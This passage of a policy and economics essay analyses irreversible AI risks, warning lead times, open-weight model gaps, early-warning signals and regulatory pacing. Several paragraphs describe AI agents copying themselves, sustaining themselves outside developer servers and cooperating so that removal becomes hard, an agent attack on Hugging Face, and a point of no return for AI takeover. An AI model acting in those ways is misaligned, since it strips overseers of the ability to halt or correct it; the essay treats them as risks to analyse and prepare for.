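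Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives with time, whatever the decision-maker does. Other economists objected that sometimes people can learn only by going ahead. Fisher and Hanemann agree that this strengthens the case for some development, and give the example of oil off the coast of California, where companies have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough to sell. They think such cases are less common in decisions about nature, because scientists can usually study a forest's plants without anyone cutting the forest down. Charlier's *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* (1997) makes a related argument about genetically modified organisms, showing that the irreversibility effect can disappear if only an irreversible commitment can produce the information.

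The value of a trial therefore depends on how much of the step people must take to learn from it. Suppose the company can't withdraw its system but can deploy it to a share s of its customers, and that this reveals whether the system has the fault. The company expects −2s from that share and 8(1 − s) from the remaining customers, who get the system only if it proves sound, for a total of 8 − 10s. A trial with 5 per cent of customers is worth 7.5, nearly as much as the company would have gained by using outside testers. A trial that needs half of the customers is worth 3, and one that needs 80 per cent is worth nothing.

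A small trial works only if the harm is also confined to the customers in it. An insurance company can run a pilot in one branch, and any losses will be limited to that branch. A developer can't publish weights to 5 per cent of the world, because any recipient can pass them on, so even the smallest trial may amount to a full release. Even a well-confined pilot may miss a danger that arises only when every firm takes the same step.

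### What people can still do after a late warning

So far the only possible response to a warning has been to hold the system back or withdraw it, so a warning was worth nothing to a company that had deployed and couldn't withdraw. Fisher and Krutilla distinguish consequences that are impossible to reverse from those that are difficult to ameliorate, or make less bad. For example, losing an organism that fixes nitrogen in the soil may be irreversible, but farmers can make up for part of the loss with fertiliser. A late warning is valuable to the extent that people can still make the consequences less bad.

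People warned after a system's release can still limit its further spread. If harm is proportional to the number of users, and half of the eventual users already have the system when the warning comes, stopping distribution prevents the other half of the harm. It doesn't help where a single copy is enough to cause the harm. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) presents a mathematical model of decisions to publish weights. It distinguishes sophisticated adversaries, who will look for a substitute if they can't get a particular model, from opportunistic ones, who become more numerous as access gets easier. Removing a published model from the popular download sites would do little to stop the sophisticated group, but it could reduce the number of opportunists.

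People can also prepare. Suppose the company that can't withdraw could reduce the loss from 100 to 60 by spending 20 on defences. This isn't worthwhile as a precaution, because a 20 per cent chance of saving 40 is worth only 8 on average. It becomes worthwhile if the company learns that the system is harmful, so the late warning is worth 0.2 × (40 − 20), or 4. If the same defences cost only 5, the company should buy them in advance. The warning would then only save it from buying them for a harmless system, which is worth 0.8 × 5, or 4 again. Warnings about irreversible harm matter most for defences that are too expensive to buy for every possible danger but cheap enough to buy for a known one.

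Preparation is often a race. Commey considers a period in which a developer gives a model to selected defenders before publishing it, and calculates the chance that they put their protection in place before adversaries get an equivalent model and before publication:

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the yearly rate at which defenders finish, λ is the rate at which adversaries obtain a substitute, and τ is the length of the head start in years. In Commey's basic example, defenders need about five months on average and adversaries about 13, and a one-year head start succeeds about 70 per cent of the time. If defenders need two years and adversaries three months, a head start succeeds about 11 per cent of the time, whether it lasts one year or is unlimited. These rates are illustrations, not estimates. The formula also applies after a late warning, if λ is the rate at which attackers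 learn to use what they already have. The time since the warning then matters less than how fast the two sides work.

Defenders of software usually have more to do than attackers. They must find a flaw, write a repair, test it, distribute it and wait for users to install it, whereas an attacker needs only one working attack. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models this contest and finds that giving both sides the same AI model at once doesn't help the defenders and can leave them worse off. They do better if they get the stronger model first. The paper cites Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, which used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to find and repair 271 flaws before the public could use the model. The paper's estimates of what each side can do come from a panel of language models instead of human experts, so the direction of the result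 is more credible than its size.

After publication, defenders no longer have the stronger model to themselves, and repairing a flaw can temporarily put users who haven't installed the repair in more danger. Attackers can compare the repaired program with the old one to find out what changed, which used to take days or weeks and now takes hours, according to Landolt and colleagues. A late warning to software companies is therefore worth more when users can update quickly.

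A late warning can also improve the next decision. Suppose the company is considering a second system of the same design, which has the fault if and only if the first one does. Without evidence from the first system, the company would have to reject the second, but with it the company has an expected gain of 8. If the first system is an imperfect guide, with a miss rate of 30 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, the evidence is worth only 1.2. A laboratory that changes its training methods with every generation will therefore learn less from each failure than one that changes them slowly. These gains are possible only if someone can still decide about the second system after the first loss.

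Other developers can learn from the failure too. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, led Anthropic to review its own tests. If five other developers face the same choice and have not yet deployed, the warning that came too late for the first company is worth 8 to each of them, or 40 in total. They benefit only if they hear about it, and the company that made the mistake may prefer to keep quiet.

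If developers can discover a fault only by deploying, each would like another to go first. The first to deploy expects a payoff of −2, while each of the five others expects 8 from watching. The group gains 38, but no developer has a reason to volunteer unless the others share the loss. This calculation also leaves out the possibility that the harm falls on people who aren't developers and gain nothing from the lesson.

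### Weights, agents, dependence and lost skills

Publishing a model's weights cannot be undone, but developers of open-weight models can get some warnings while they can still withhold the weights, by testing the model themselves or offering it first as a hosted service. If a danger appears only after strangers have modified the weights, developers can discover it only by publishing them, and the warning can then help only with defences and later models.

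Even a perfect warning before publication is worth less if another developer will soon publish an equally dangerous model. Suppose the company in the example counts harm to everyone, and a rival has a 25 per cent chance of causing the loss of 100 even if the company holds back a harmful system. The warning's value falls from 8 to 5. If the chance is 50 per cent or more, the warning is worth nothing, because holding back prevents too little harm to justify giving up the first period's benefit. In Commey's basic example, sophisticated adversaries have a 61 per cent chance of finding a substitute within a year. The company's warning recovers its value if rivals also hear it and hold back.

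When agents run on a developer's own servers, a warning keeps its full value as long as the developer can end the runs, though it can't undo what the agents have already done to other people's computers. If agents sustained themselves elsewhere, removing them would get harder as their number grew. If those agents cooperated, the difficulty could jump, because defences that would have stopped a small group may fail against a large one. A warning would then quickly lose much of its value.

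Economic dependence most closely fits the pattern in the first table, where withdrawal becomes more expensive. Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed its job cuts while most of the affected staff could still return to their own jobs. A firm that has relied on AI for longer has good reason to pay for early information, because it can no longer withdraw cheaply as a precaution but may still be able to afford withdrawal if it becomes necessary.

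The value of a warning about lost capacity can be harder to estimate, because the loss may become harder to reverse slowly at first and then suddenly. In Lambiotte's simulated price cut, a warning after 15 time units would have been worth as much as one at the beginning, but a warning after 17 would have been worth almost nothing. In the profession that stops taking on trainees, the loss grows more steadily, as each year of delay before it starts again lowers the eventual minimum number of experts by ten. A ministry that counted only experts would notice nothing for the first ten years, so it would also have to count trainees.

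## Whether a warning can arrive before the crossing

A ministry that counts trainees would notice within a year that a profession had stopped hiring them, nine years before the number of experts began to fall. But this lead time between the warning and the crossing is shorter than the response time, because a new expert takes ten years to train. Even if hiring restarted at once, the profession would later be ten experts short.

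A warning can prevent a crossing only if the lead time is longer than the response time. Response time includes noticing the warning, deciding what to do, doing it and waiting for it to work. Any time the system can safely spend beyond the threshold adds to the lead time, so a warning may still help just after the crossing. Publishing a popular model's weights allows almost no such time.

One of OpenAI's teams first noticed warning signs about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The company could have stopped the runs quickly, but it didn't recognise what the signs meant. A warning about agents on a developer's own servers can therefore come in time, provided somebody understands it.

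Lead time is harder to judge when it is estimated from a trend. If officials raise the alarm when an ability reaches a quarter of the level they consider dangerous, it has to double twice more to reach that level. In November 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks the best models could complete was doubling every eight months, which would give officials 16 months. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI revised the estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026, which would cut the lead time to just over nine months. A response that takes a year would be in time only under the first estimate. Newer models then exceeded the revised projection too. Even at 4.7 months per doubling, officials who need a year would have to raise the alarm at about a sixth of the dangerous level.

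### Slower recovery near a threshold

Ecologists and climate scientists look for warnings in a system's own behaviour. Near some thresholds, a system recovers more slowly from small shocks. In the cubic equation from earlier, a small disturbance to the low state shrinks at a rate of 3x² − 1, where x is the resting state. The rate is 2 when the driver b is zero and falls to zero at the forward threshold, where x is −0.577.

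| Driver b | Time for a small shock to shrink to about a third | Typical fluctuation, compared with b = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 units | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 units | 1.2 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 units | 1.5 |
| 0.38 | 5.3 units | 3.2 |

The last column assumes that small random shocks arrive steadily. Fluctuations grow because each shock has faded less by the time the next one comes, which also makes successive measurements more alike.

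Carpenter and colleagues (2011) tested the idea on a whole lake, gradually adding predatory fish over three years and monitoring a neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signals appeared more than a year before the food web finished changing. Boulton, Lenton and Boers (2022) looked for the same signals in satellite data on the Amazon and found that more than three-quarters of the forest had been losing its ability to recover since the early 2000s.

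Self-copying agents might produce a similar signal. When the reproduction number R is below 1, outbreaks die out, but they get larger as R approaches 1. An outbreak that starts from one copy averages 2 copies in total when R is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 20 when it is 0.95. If security teams recorded every small outbreak and the average size kept growing, they would have reason to think that R was approaching 1.

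For economic dependence, the equivalent signal would be firms taking longer to resume work without AI, for instance a day in one year's outages and a week in the next year's. But the outages would have to affect AI in general, since customers who lose a single model, as they did with Fable 5, can switch to another.

### When there is no signal

Slower recovery doesn't warn of a sudden large shock. When b is 0.3, a shock of 0.5 moves the system into its high state, yet small disturbances still fade in little more than one unit of time. Slower recovery also fails as a warning when b changes quickly. If b rises by 0.08 per unit of time, it goes from 0.3 to the threshold in about one unit, roughly the time a single recovery takes, so an observer would hardly see one shock fade before the low state disappeared.

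The signal also appears late and takes a lot of data to detect. At b = 0.3 the system has covered more than three-quarters of the distance to the threshold, but its fluctuations are only 50% larger than at the start. An estimate of their size from twelve monthly figures is typically off by about a fifth, so a 50% increase could easily go undetected. Many figures on AI use come out less often than monthly, and survey questions often change.

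Some crossings give no signal of this kind. The number of public copies of a model's weights stays at zero until the developer publishes them, so there are no growing fluctuations to detect. The only warnings come from tests of the model or an announcement of the plan. Moonshot's promise to publish Kimi K3's weights, for example, gave governments eleven days to prevent the release. Agents that grow only in large groups could also take defenders by surprise. In Crawley and Tanaka's example, groups of 16 die out quickly however many of them appear, so observing them would not show whether a group of 500 would grow.

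Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy*, object that many studies take their evidence from systems already known to have collapsed, finding warning signals in the years before. But a system can also collapse purely by chance. To do so, it has to drift towards the border between its two states, and that drift can look like slower recovery and growing fluctuations. In their simulations of systems that had tipped by chance, common warning statistics gave too many false alarms.

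A forecaster needs to know how often a signal is followed by a collapse, which is different from how often a collapse was preceded by a signal. Suppose one system in twenty is approaching a threshold, and the signal appears in 80 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the others. Then only about 30 per cent of the systems that show the signal are approaching a threshold. Repeated experiments avoid this problem because researchers can include the systems that didn't collapse. People who look to history for lessons about AI have no such safeguard and tend to pick technologies that transformed society.

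### The head start that hosted models provide

The release of a hosted model can be a warning. Open-weight models have usually matched the best hosted ones within months, so when a hosted model shows a dangerous ability, defenders can expect an open-weight model with the same ability, which nobody can withdraw once it is released. This delay is one of the few lead times in AI that people can measure.

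Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has repeatedly measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Its *Open-weight models* lists an average gap of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. The four-month gap corresponds to eight points on Epoch AI's index of general ability, which Epoch AI compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The gap is longer for cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* compared hosted models with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025.

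*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest and shortest figure. It counts the days from when a publicly available hosted model first matched an open-weight model's score to when that model's weights became public. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which led the open-weight models in December, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind on 1 December. Raschka also calculates that Kimi was 93 days behind on 3 December, but that includes the 29 days after its release, so defenders had only 64 days before the weights were public.

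These estimates differ partly because they measure different abilities and use different tests. According to *How far behind are open models*, public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that measuring all models with a single set of tests is a mistake, because every test reflects the period when it was designed.

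Policy can also change the gap. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports an estimate that the gap could grow to nine months if chip controls and defences against distillation hold Chinese laboratories back. AISI does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps in cyber ability that two hosted models made in April 2026.

The gap has two weaknesses as a measure of lead time. It counts only published models, so it doesn't cover a government that trains a capable model in secret or a thief who steals one. It also leaves out price. AISI found that, on tasks both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. An open model may therefore arrive months later but make the same ability affordable to far more people.

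### What can be done in a few months

Some responses fit easily into a gap of two to seven months. The US directive against Fable 5 came three days after the model's release and needed no new law. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox security bugs in April 2026, after getting early access to Claude Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months. Mozilla writes in *The zero-days are numbered* that "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively." But most organisations that depend on old software don't have a dedicated security team, as Mozilla does.

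Writing a fix is only the first part of the response. Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after releasing a fix, to protect people who are slow to update (*Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, 2026). Those months could use up most of the gap. Meanwhile, attackers can study the fix itself. In October, Epoch AI reported that an open-weight model could turn published fixes into working attacks before users received the update.

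Attackers can also adapt faster than defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes a critic of open releases who says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. The same article mentions that Hugging Face used an open-weight model to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents, so open models can speed up a defender's response too.

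Passing a new law takes far longer than the gap. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024, with many of its duties starting later. A government that begins drafting a law when a hosted model shows a dangerous ability will probably finish long after open-weight models have the same ability, so it can act within the gap only if it already has the legal power. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary review of advanced models doesn't cover open-weight ones so far. Defences against biological weapons would also come too late if Amodei is right that they need several years even in the best case.

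People can respond to a warning faster if they prepare for it. On 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical method, found by its models, for attacking two new encryption standards. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the method is faster than existing ones only for keys much larger than anyone uses. If practical attacks ever follow, the warning will have come long before them. Anthropic recommended systems whose owners can switch encryption quickly if somebody finds a flaw. An organisation that built such a system now could respond much faster to a later warning, without knowing in advance which encryption method would fail.

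### Tests that run out of difficult tasks

A test can't provide a timely warning about an ability it doesn't detect. In May 2026 METR cautioned that its estimates of task length were unreliable above 16 hours with the tasks it then had. Suppose a test has 100 tasks and only five take longer than 16 hours. A model that can do 20-hour tasks and one that can do 60-hour tasks will both solve nearly all of the other 95, so the difference between their scores depends on five results. If one of those five tasks is faulty or happens to suit the weaker model, that model can score higher. Researchers can write longer tasks, but a human expert must spend days or weeks on each one to establish how long it takes.

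Tests can also understate or overstate what a model can do. AISI thinks its results slightly understate the abilities of open-weight models, because its staff made no special effort to get the best performance out of them, and an attacker might. But its simulated networks have no defenders who respond to an intrusion, so success there doesn't show that a model could break into a well-protected company. When a model stops partway through a long attack, AISI can't tell whether it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to carry out a long plan.

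Measurements of society have similar problems. In Lambiotte's simulations of workers and AI, populations with the same number of AI users and the same average skill went in opposite directions. A government that monitored only those two numbers might not know which way its workforce was heading, even with perfect data.

Even complete measurements would leave the threshold's position uncertain. Abrams, Pereira and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems*, describe a threshold as a surface, because its position on any one driver depends on the others. The Amazon forest's stability, for example, depends on at least temperature, rainfall, dry-season intensity and deforestation. They add that a system may respond only slightly, or in proportion, until it reaches the threshold. With AI, the capability at which an agent becomes dangerous depends on what permissions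 people give it and how well others protect their computers. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports that several participants in an expert discussion had trouble translating between capability thresholds and risk thresholds, as one would expect if the dangerous level of capability keeps moving.

### Crossings that nobody notices

Harm can appear long after the crossing that caused it. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, notes that some encrypted data collected today could still do damage if decrypted ten years from now. If a spy agency copies a diplomatic archive it can't yet read, the archive's owner sees no loss that day. Better encryption introduced five years later will protect new messages but not the copy.

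Kokotajlo made a similar point about AI in a 2020 post, *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*. He argued that the date that matters is when people lose the ability to reduce the risk significantly, which could come years before anything that looks like a takeover. A point of no return in this sense depends on what people can still do, so measuring AI systems alone cannot detect it. Detecting it would require listing the available responses and judging whether each still had time to work. People can misjudge this either way, and those who wrongly conclude that it is too late may give up while they could still help.

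*Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (Liski and Salanié, 2020) models a decision-maker who raises something to levels nobody has tried. Each new level may trigger a catastrophe that appears only after a random delay, so at any moment past increases may already have triggered one.

Years without visible harm give little reassurance that no threshold has been crossed. Suppose AI use rises by one step a year, each step has a 4 per cent chance of crossing a threshold, and after a crossing there is a 20 per cent chance each year that the harm becomes visible. After ten years without visible harm, there is still about a 17 per cent chance that a threshold has been crossed. If the yearly chance of the harm becoming visible is only 5 per cent, the figure is 28 per cent, not much below the 34 per cent we would calculate without knowing whether any harm had become visible.

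Waiting provides information even when nobody takes another step. If people stop after the ten years in the first case and see no harm for five more years, the chance that they have already crossed the threshold falls from 17 to about 6 per cent. Liski and Salanié find that it can be best to stop for a time and then resume. The value of such a pause depends on the length of the delay between crossing and harm, which nobody knows for most effects of AI.

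### The Silicon Boundaries proposal

In March 2026 the University of Oxford's Oxford Sustainable Finance Group and Theia Finance Labs proposed to mark in advance the thresholds at which AI's contribution to social instability outweighs its benefits. *AI could push society past points of no return, new research warns* (Oxford Sustainable Finance Group, 2026) announced a three-year programme on these thresholds, called "Silicon Boundaries". According to the group's *Silicon Boundaries*, the first version has 45 boundaries in nine categories, including political stability, health and the soundness of the financial system. The idea comes from planetary boundaries, which environmental scientists use to describe how far people can safely alter the climate and other natural systems.

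The definition combines two different things, harm overtaking benefits and a tipping point. A technology's harm can overtake its benefits gradually and fall again when people use it less. A tipping point, as Abrams and colleagues define it, also needs self-reinforcing feedback, an abrupt response and a change that persists. The Oxford group says only that crossing a boundary can cause irreversible change "in some cases", so it would have to establish which of the 45 boundaries those are.

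In slides from March, the Oxford Sustainable Finance Group argued that AI and related technologies may already have crossed some boundaries, "temporarily or even permanently". The group is still working out usable thresholds and indicators, so the boundaries can't yet serve as warnings. Without an indicator, nobody can check whether the group is right, and people who disagree about AI will disagree about the boundaries as well.

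A Silicon Boundary is also set at the threshold itself, the point where harm exceeds benefit, so a government that learns it has reached one has no time left to respond. Steffen and colleagues, who revised the planetary boundaries in 2015, placed them short of the estimated thresholds, partly to give society time to react. A more useful Silicon Boundary would be set below the threshold by at least the amount that AI use is likely to grow during the response.

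The proposal's best feature is that its boundaries can move. The Oxford group expects a society to be able to absorb more AI where regulation, training and institutions are strong, and less where these weaken. This fits Abrams and colleagues' description of thresholds as surfaces. It also means that a country could cross a boundary without using any more AI, for instance by closing the courses that teach people to work without it.

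Indicators should measure a society's ability to recover as well as its use of AI. One candidate is the number of trainees needed to replace the experts who will retire ten years from now, which a ministry could work out today from the experts' ages.

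## The case for acting before the warning, and the objections

Some warnings will come too late however carefully people measure, so one response is to stop depending on them. The argument for holding back before there is any specific sign of danger has four premises:

1. Some crossings are irreversible.
2. Nobody knows exactly where the thresholds lie.
3. Warnings may come too late, or only from the crossing itself.
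4. People who hold back can change their minds later at a moderate cost.

The conclusion is that people should slow down, or stop short, before any warning arrives.

The argument depends on an asymmetry, which is that a laboratory can reverse a needless decision to wait by proceeding next year, but can't undo a mistaken decision to proceed. If waiting also causes permanent losses, the asymmetry shrinks and may even reverse.

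The strongest recent case for acting before the warning comes from Anthropic's chief executive. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing harm can keep up. He doesn't claim to know where any threshold lies, and he expects progress to go on seeming fast. His company would bear some of the cost, although rules that slowed the whole industry might also protect a leading company's position. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) added that pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", so many objections to a halt don't apply to his proposal. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes a reader of an earlier open letter who compared pausing to braking a car, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine that nobody can turn off.

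### How far to go when the threshold's position is unknown

An irreversible change can be good. People eradicated smallpox intending that it would never come back. The first premise therefore requires that crossing the threshold be very harmful as well as permanent, and for AI the evidence of this is uneven. Publishing a model's weights cannot be undone, but many published models do little harm. Commonwealth Bank of Australia's call-centre job cuts were harmful, but the bank reversed them within a month.

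Not knowing where the threshold lies doesn't settle how far to go either. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a threshold lies somewhere in the next ten steps of AI use, with each step equally likely, and otherwise there is none. Each step brings a benefit of 8, and crossing the threshold causes a loss of 100 that people would notice at once. The first step has a 5 per cent chance of crossing, so its average loss is 5 and people should take it. Each safe step makes it more likely that there is no threshold, but it also raises the chance that the next step crosses one, because fewer possible positions remain. After eight safe steps, the ninth has an 8.3 per cent chance of crossing, so its average loss exceeds its benefit and people should stop.

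If they were certain that one of the ten steps crossed a threshold, the first step would carry a 10 per cent risk and they shouldn't take it. If the odds that a threshold exists were even again and each step brought a benefit of 10, they should take all ten. The same uncertainty about where a threshold lies can justify stopping at once, stopping late or not stopping, depending on the odds that one exists, which people disagree about most.

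The premise about warnings also leaves a temporary slowdown with no natural end. If people can learn about a danger only by crossing the threshold, they learn nothing by waiting, and the reason for holding back this year will apply equally next year. Advocates of delay need something to improve in the meantime, such as knowledge of the danger or protection against it. Amodei is relying on better protection, so his case depends on how quickly safety research can produce it.

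### What a slower pace would cost

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) that nobody has measured this. He examines two promises that a regulator might make together. One is a ceiling on the monthly risk of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The other is a deadline for development, so that a rival doesn't take the lead.

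Gan's scenario uses the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It starts with an AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with one that outperforms top human experts at almost all mental work. At full speed this takes 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. The group thinks a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped, so Gan allows 12 months of delay, for a total of 30 months.

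Without any protection, the final system's monthly risk would be about 57 times the ceiling, which is close to the 1 per cent a month that the AI Futures Project gives as an example. Safety research would have to halve the risk almost six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months if the laboratory puts all its computing power into safety, so this would take about 17 of the 30 months. If safety research were less than 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes, no policy could keep both promises.

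Growth in computing power offsets part of the loss from delay. In the scenario, computing power quadruples every year, so a laboratory that starts a year late can follow the original development schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety research or customers. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, the plan of this kind that loses the least value spends seven and a half months on safety alone, and customers lose 4.1 per cent of the value of AI services over five years. Under a more cautious plan, which would work even if safety research were much less productive, customers lose 13 per cent of the five-year value, including all of the value of the first two years. The cautious plan leaves an 8 per cent chance of catastrophe at the lowest productivity it is designed for.

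These losses would look moderate to anyone who believed the 75 per cent figure, and high to someone who put the risk at 1 per cent. The risk figures are judgements, and Gan does not convert risk and lost services into a common unit. His results are more useful for the relations they show, particularly that a late pause can't make up for a ceiling the laboratory has already exceeded, which favours acting early.

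A pause also removes only one of the two risks Gan distinguishes, the danger of advancing to a stronger model. The danger of running existing models remains. If they carry a 1 per cent monthly risk of catastrophe, the risk over a year's pause is still about 11 per cent. Pausing is therefore safer than going ahead only if people use the time to make existing systems safer, or if the next model would have been much more dangerous.

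### Losses that a delay makes permanent

A delay can make some of AI's benefits arrive too late for people who need them. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If AI would speed up such cures, a general delay of a year would mean the deaths of some people who could have been saved, and resuming development would not bring them back. Nobody knows how many, because that depends on how much AI speeds up medicine and on whether a slowdown would affect medical uses at all. A rule that slowed only the training of the most advanced models would leave hospitals free to use existing ones.

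A laboratory or country that delays may also lose its lead permanently. The AI Futures Project puts the leading country's advantage over its closest rival at four to eight months. Suppose the leader has a 90 per cent chance of developing a powerful system safely if it goes ahead now and a 95 per cent chance if it waits, while the rival would have an 80 per cent chance. If the rival is as likely as not to get there first during the delay, waiting lowers the overall chance of a safe outcome to 87.5 per cent. With these figures, the delay is worthwhile only if the chance of losing the lead is below a third.

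The argument that delay would help a less careful rival is weaker if the rival slows down too, which is why Amodei wants international coordination with China as well as continued controls on chip exports. It is also weaker if the rival is just as careful as the leader. Claims that a delay would let someone worse take the lead are often hard to check, and every competitor has a reason to make them.

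Regulation can outlast its purpose too. The US Federal Aviation Administration banned civil supersonic flights over land in 1973, mainly because of the noise of sonic booms. The ban was still in force in June 2025, when President Trump ordered the agency to repeal it, although engineers had spent years working on quieter aircraft. The ban's effect is hard to judge because supersonic travel might have failed commercially anyway, but it removed much of the incentive to try.

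Restrictions can also loosen as people learn, as they did in genetic engineering. In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Researchers met at Asilomar in California the next year to discuss safeguards, and in 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines that let most of the work proceed. The agency relaxed the guidelines in the following years as experience suggested that the dangers were smaller than feared. The pause had a specific purpose, and laboratories could study the risks under containment while it lasted.

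### Two irreversible costs in one decision

Economists have found that irreversibility does not always favour caution. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, showed that Henry's irreversibility effect, the tendency to commit less when one expects to learn more, can fail. Expecting better information can justify committing either more or less now, depending on how the value of committing slightly more varies with what people later come to believe.

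Precautions can also be irreversible. Suppose a ministry uses an AI system to decide applications for benefits, and there is a 20 per cent chance that the system has a serious fault. If it does, it causes harm of 30 in each of two years, because people wrongly refused benefits lose their homes. The ministry can prevent the harm by having officials decide the difficult cases. Recruiting and training them costs 10 in either year, and the ministry can't recover the money.

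If the ministry will learn nothing more, it should act at once, because acting costs 10 and doing nothing costs 12 on average. Now suppose an audit at the end of the first year will reveal whether the fault exists. If the ministry waits for the audit and acts only if it finds the fault, its expected loss is 0.2 × (30 + 10) = 8. The prospect of better information therefore makes the ministry less cautious, even though the harm is permanent.

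If the yearly harm were 100, waiting would cost an average of 22 and the ministry should act now. With the original harm of 30, it should also act now if it could recover half its spending when the audit found no fault, because acting would then cost only 6 on average. *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 2000) analyses the same conflict in pollution control. Irreparable damage is a reason to act early, unrecoverable spending is a reason to wait, and either reason can be stronger. A precaution that people can cheaply undo is easier to justify before a warning than an equally effective one that they can't.

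### Learning by waiting and learning by deploying

Four economic models of how to regulate AI reach different conclusions largely because they assume different things about how people learn. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) assumes that people learn about a technology's dangers as time passes, and concludes that adoption should start slowly and then speed up. If the possible damage grows with the technology's productivity, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly.

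Gans (2025), in *How Learning about Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes that regulators learn from use. This generally favours faster adoption, especially if it is reversible, because harms show up sooner and regulators can respond. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, also assume learning from use, but focus on developers' incentives. They find that neither official approval nor compulsory testing is enough by itself. When testing is cheap, combining compulsory testing with developer liability for harm comes close to the best result.

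An example shows how much depends on these assumptions. Suppose a technology has a 30 per cent chance of being harmful. Each year of full use gains society 10 if the technology is safe and loses it 30 if it is harmful, and smaller-scale use has proportionally smaller effects. The example covers ten years. If people wait, they have a one-in-five chance each year of learning whether the technology is harmful. If they use it at any scale, they find out within a year. The table gives society's average result.

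| Choice | If use cannot be scaled back | If use can be scaled back |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for news | 39 | 39 |
| Start at a tenth of full scale | 55 | 63 |
| Start at half of full scale | 22 | 62 |
| Start at full scale | −20 | 61 |

If people can scale back, any kind of use is better than waiting, and even a reckless start does little harm. If they can't, waiting is better than any trial that needs more than about 29 per cent of full scale. People thinking of a hosted chatbot will usually have the right-hand column in mind, and people thinking of published weights will usually have the left-hand one in mind. The table assumes that a small trial reveals everything, which would be false if the danger appeared only at a large scale.

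Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model a firm that decides at each date how far to scale up a technology that may be good or bad. The firm learns both from scaling up and from the passage of time, and the two may interact, as when a side effect appears only after many people have used a product for several years. The firm also cares less about the harm, or more about the gains, than society does.

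### The adaptive speed limit

Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend a cap on the technology's scale that changes as evidence comes in. At each date, the regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose if it controlled the technology itself and knew only what it has learned so far. The firm pays no tax below the cap and may expand as slowly as it likes.

The speed limit works even when the firm knows much more than the regulator, because it doesn't rely on the firm to report honestly. Firms usually do know more, and Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) points out that those best placed to learn about a technology often disagree with regulators about how far to develop it, which gives them little reason to be honest.

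Suppose, for example, that evidence has lowered the chance of harm in the earlier example to 20 per cent. Full use is now worth 2 a year to society, so the cap allows it. The firm gains 10 if the technology is sound but loses only 5 if it is harmful, because most of the harm falls on others. Stopping would be better for society if the chance of harm rose above 25 per cent, but the firm stops only if it rises above 67 per cent. Any private discovery that makes the firm stop would therefore have made the regulator stop too.

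Suppose the firm runs a secret test. One time in five, the result raises the chance of harm to 80 per cent and the firm stops. Otherwise it lowers the chance to 5 per cent and the firm continues. Society gains an average of 6.4 a year instead of 2, even though the regulator never saw the test. A weaker result might raise the chance of harm only to 50 per cent, and the firm would then continue against society's interest. But the regulator's original estimate already allowed for such cases, so society still gains 2 on average. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule gives society more in the worst case.

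A tax could do better if the regulator knew the firm's interests exactly. In the example, a tax of 6.25 on a year's full use would make the firm stop at 25 per cent. But under the same tax, a more responsible firm that bore all the harm itself would stop at 20 per cent, and society would lose the 2.

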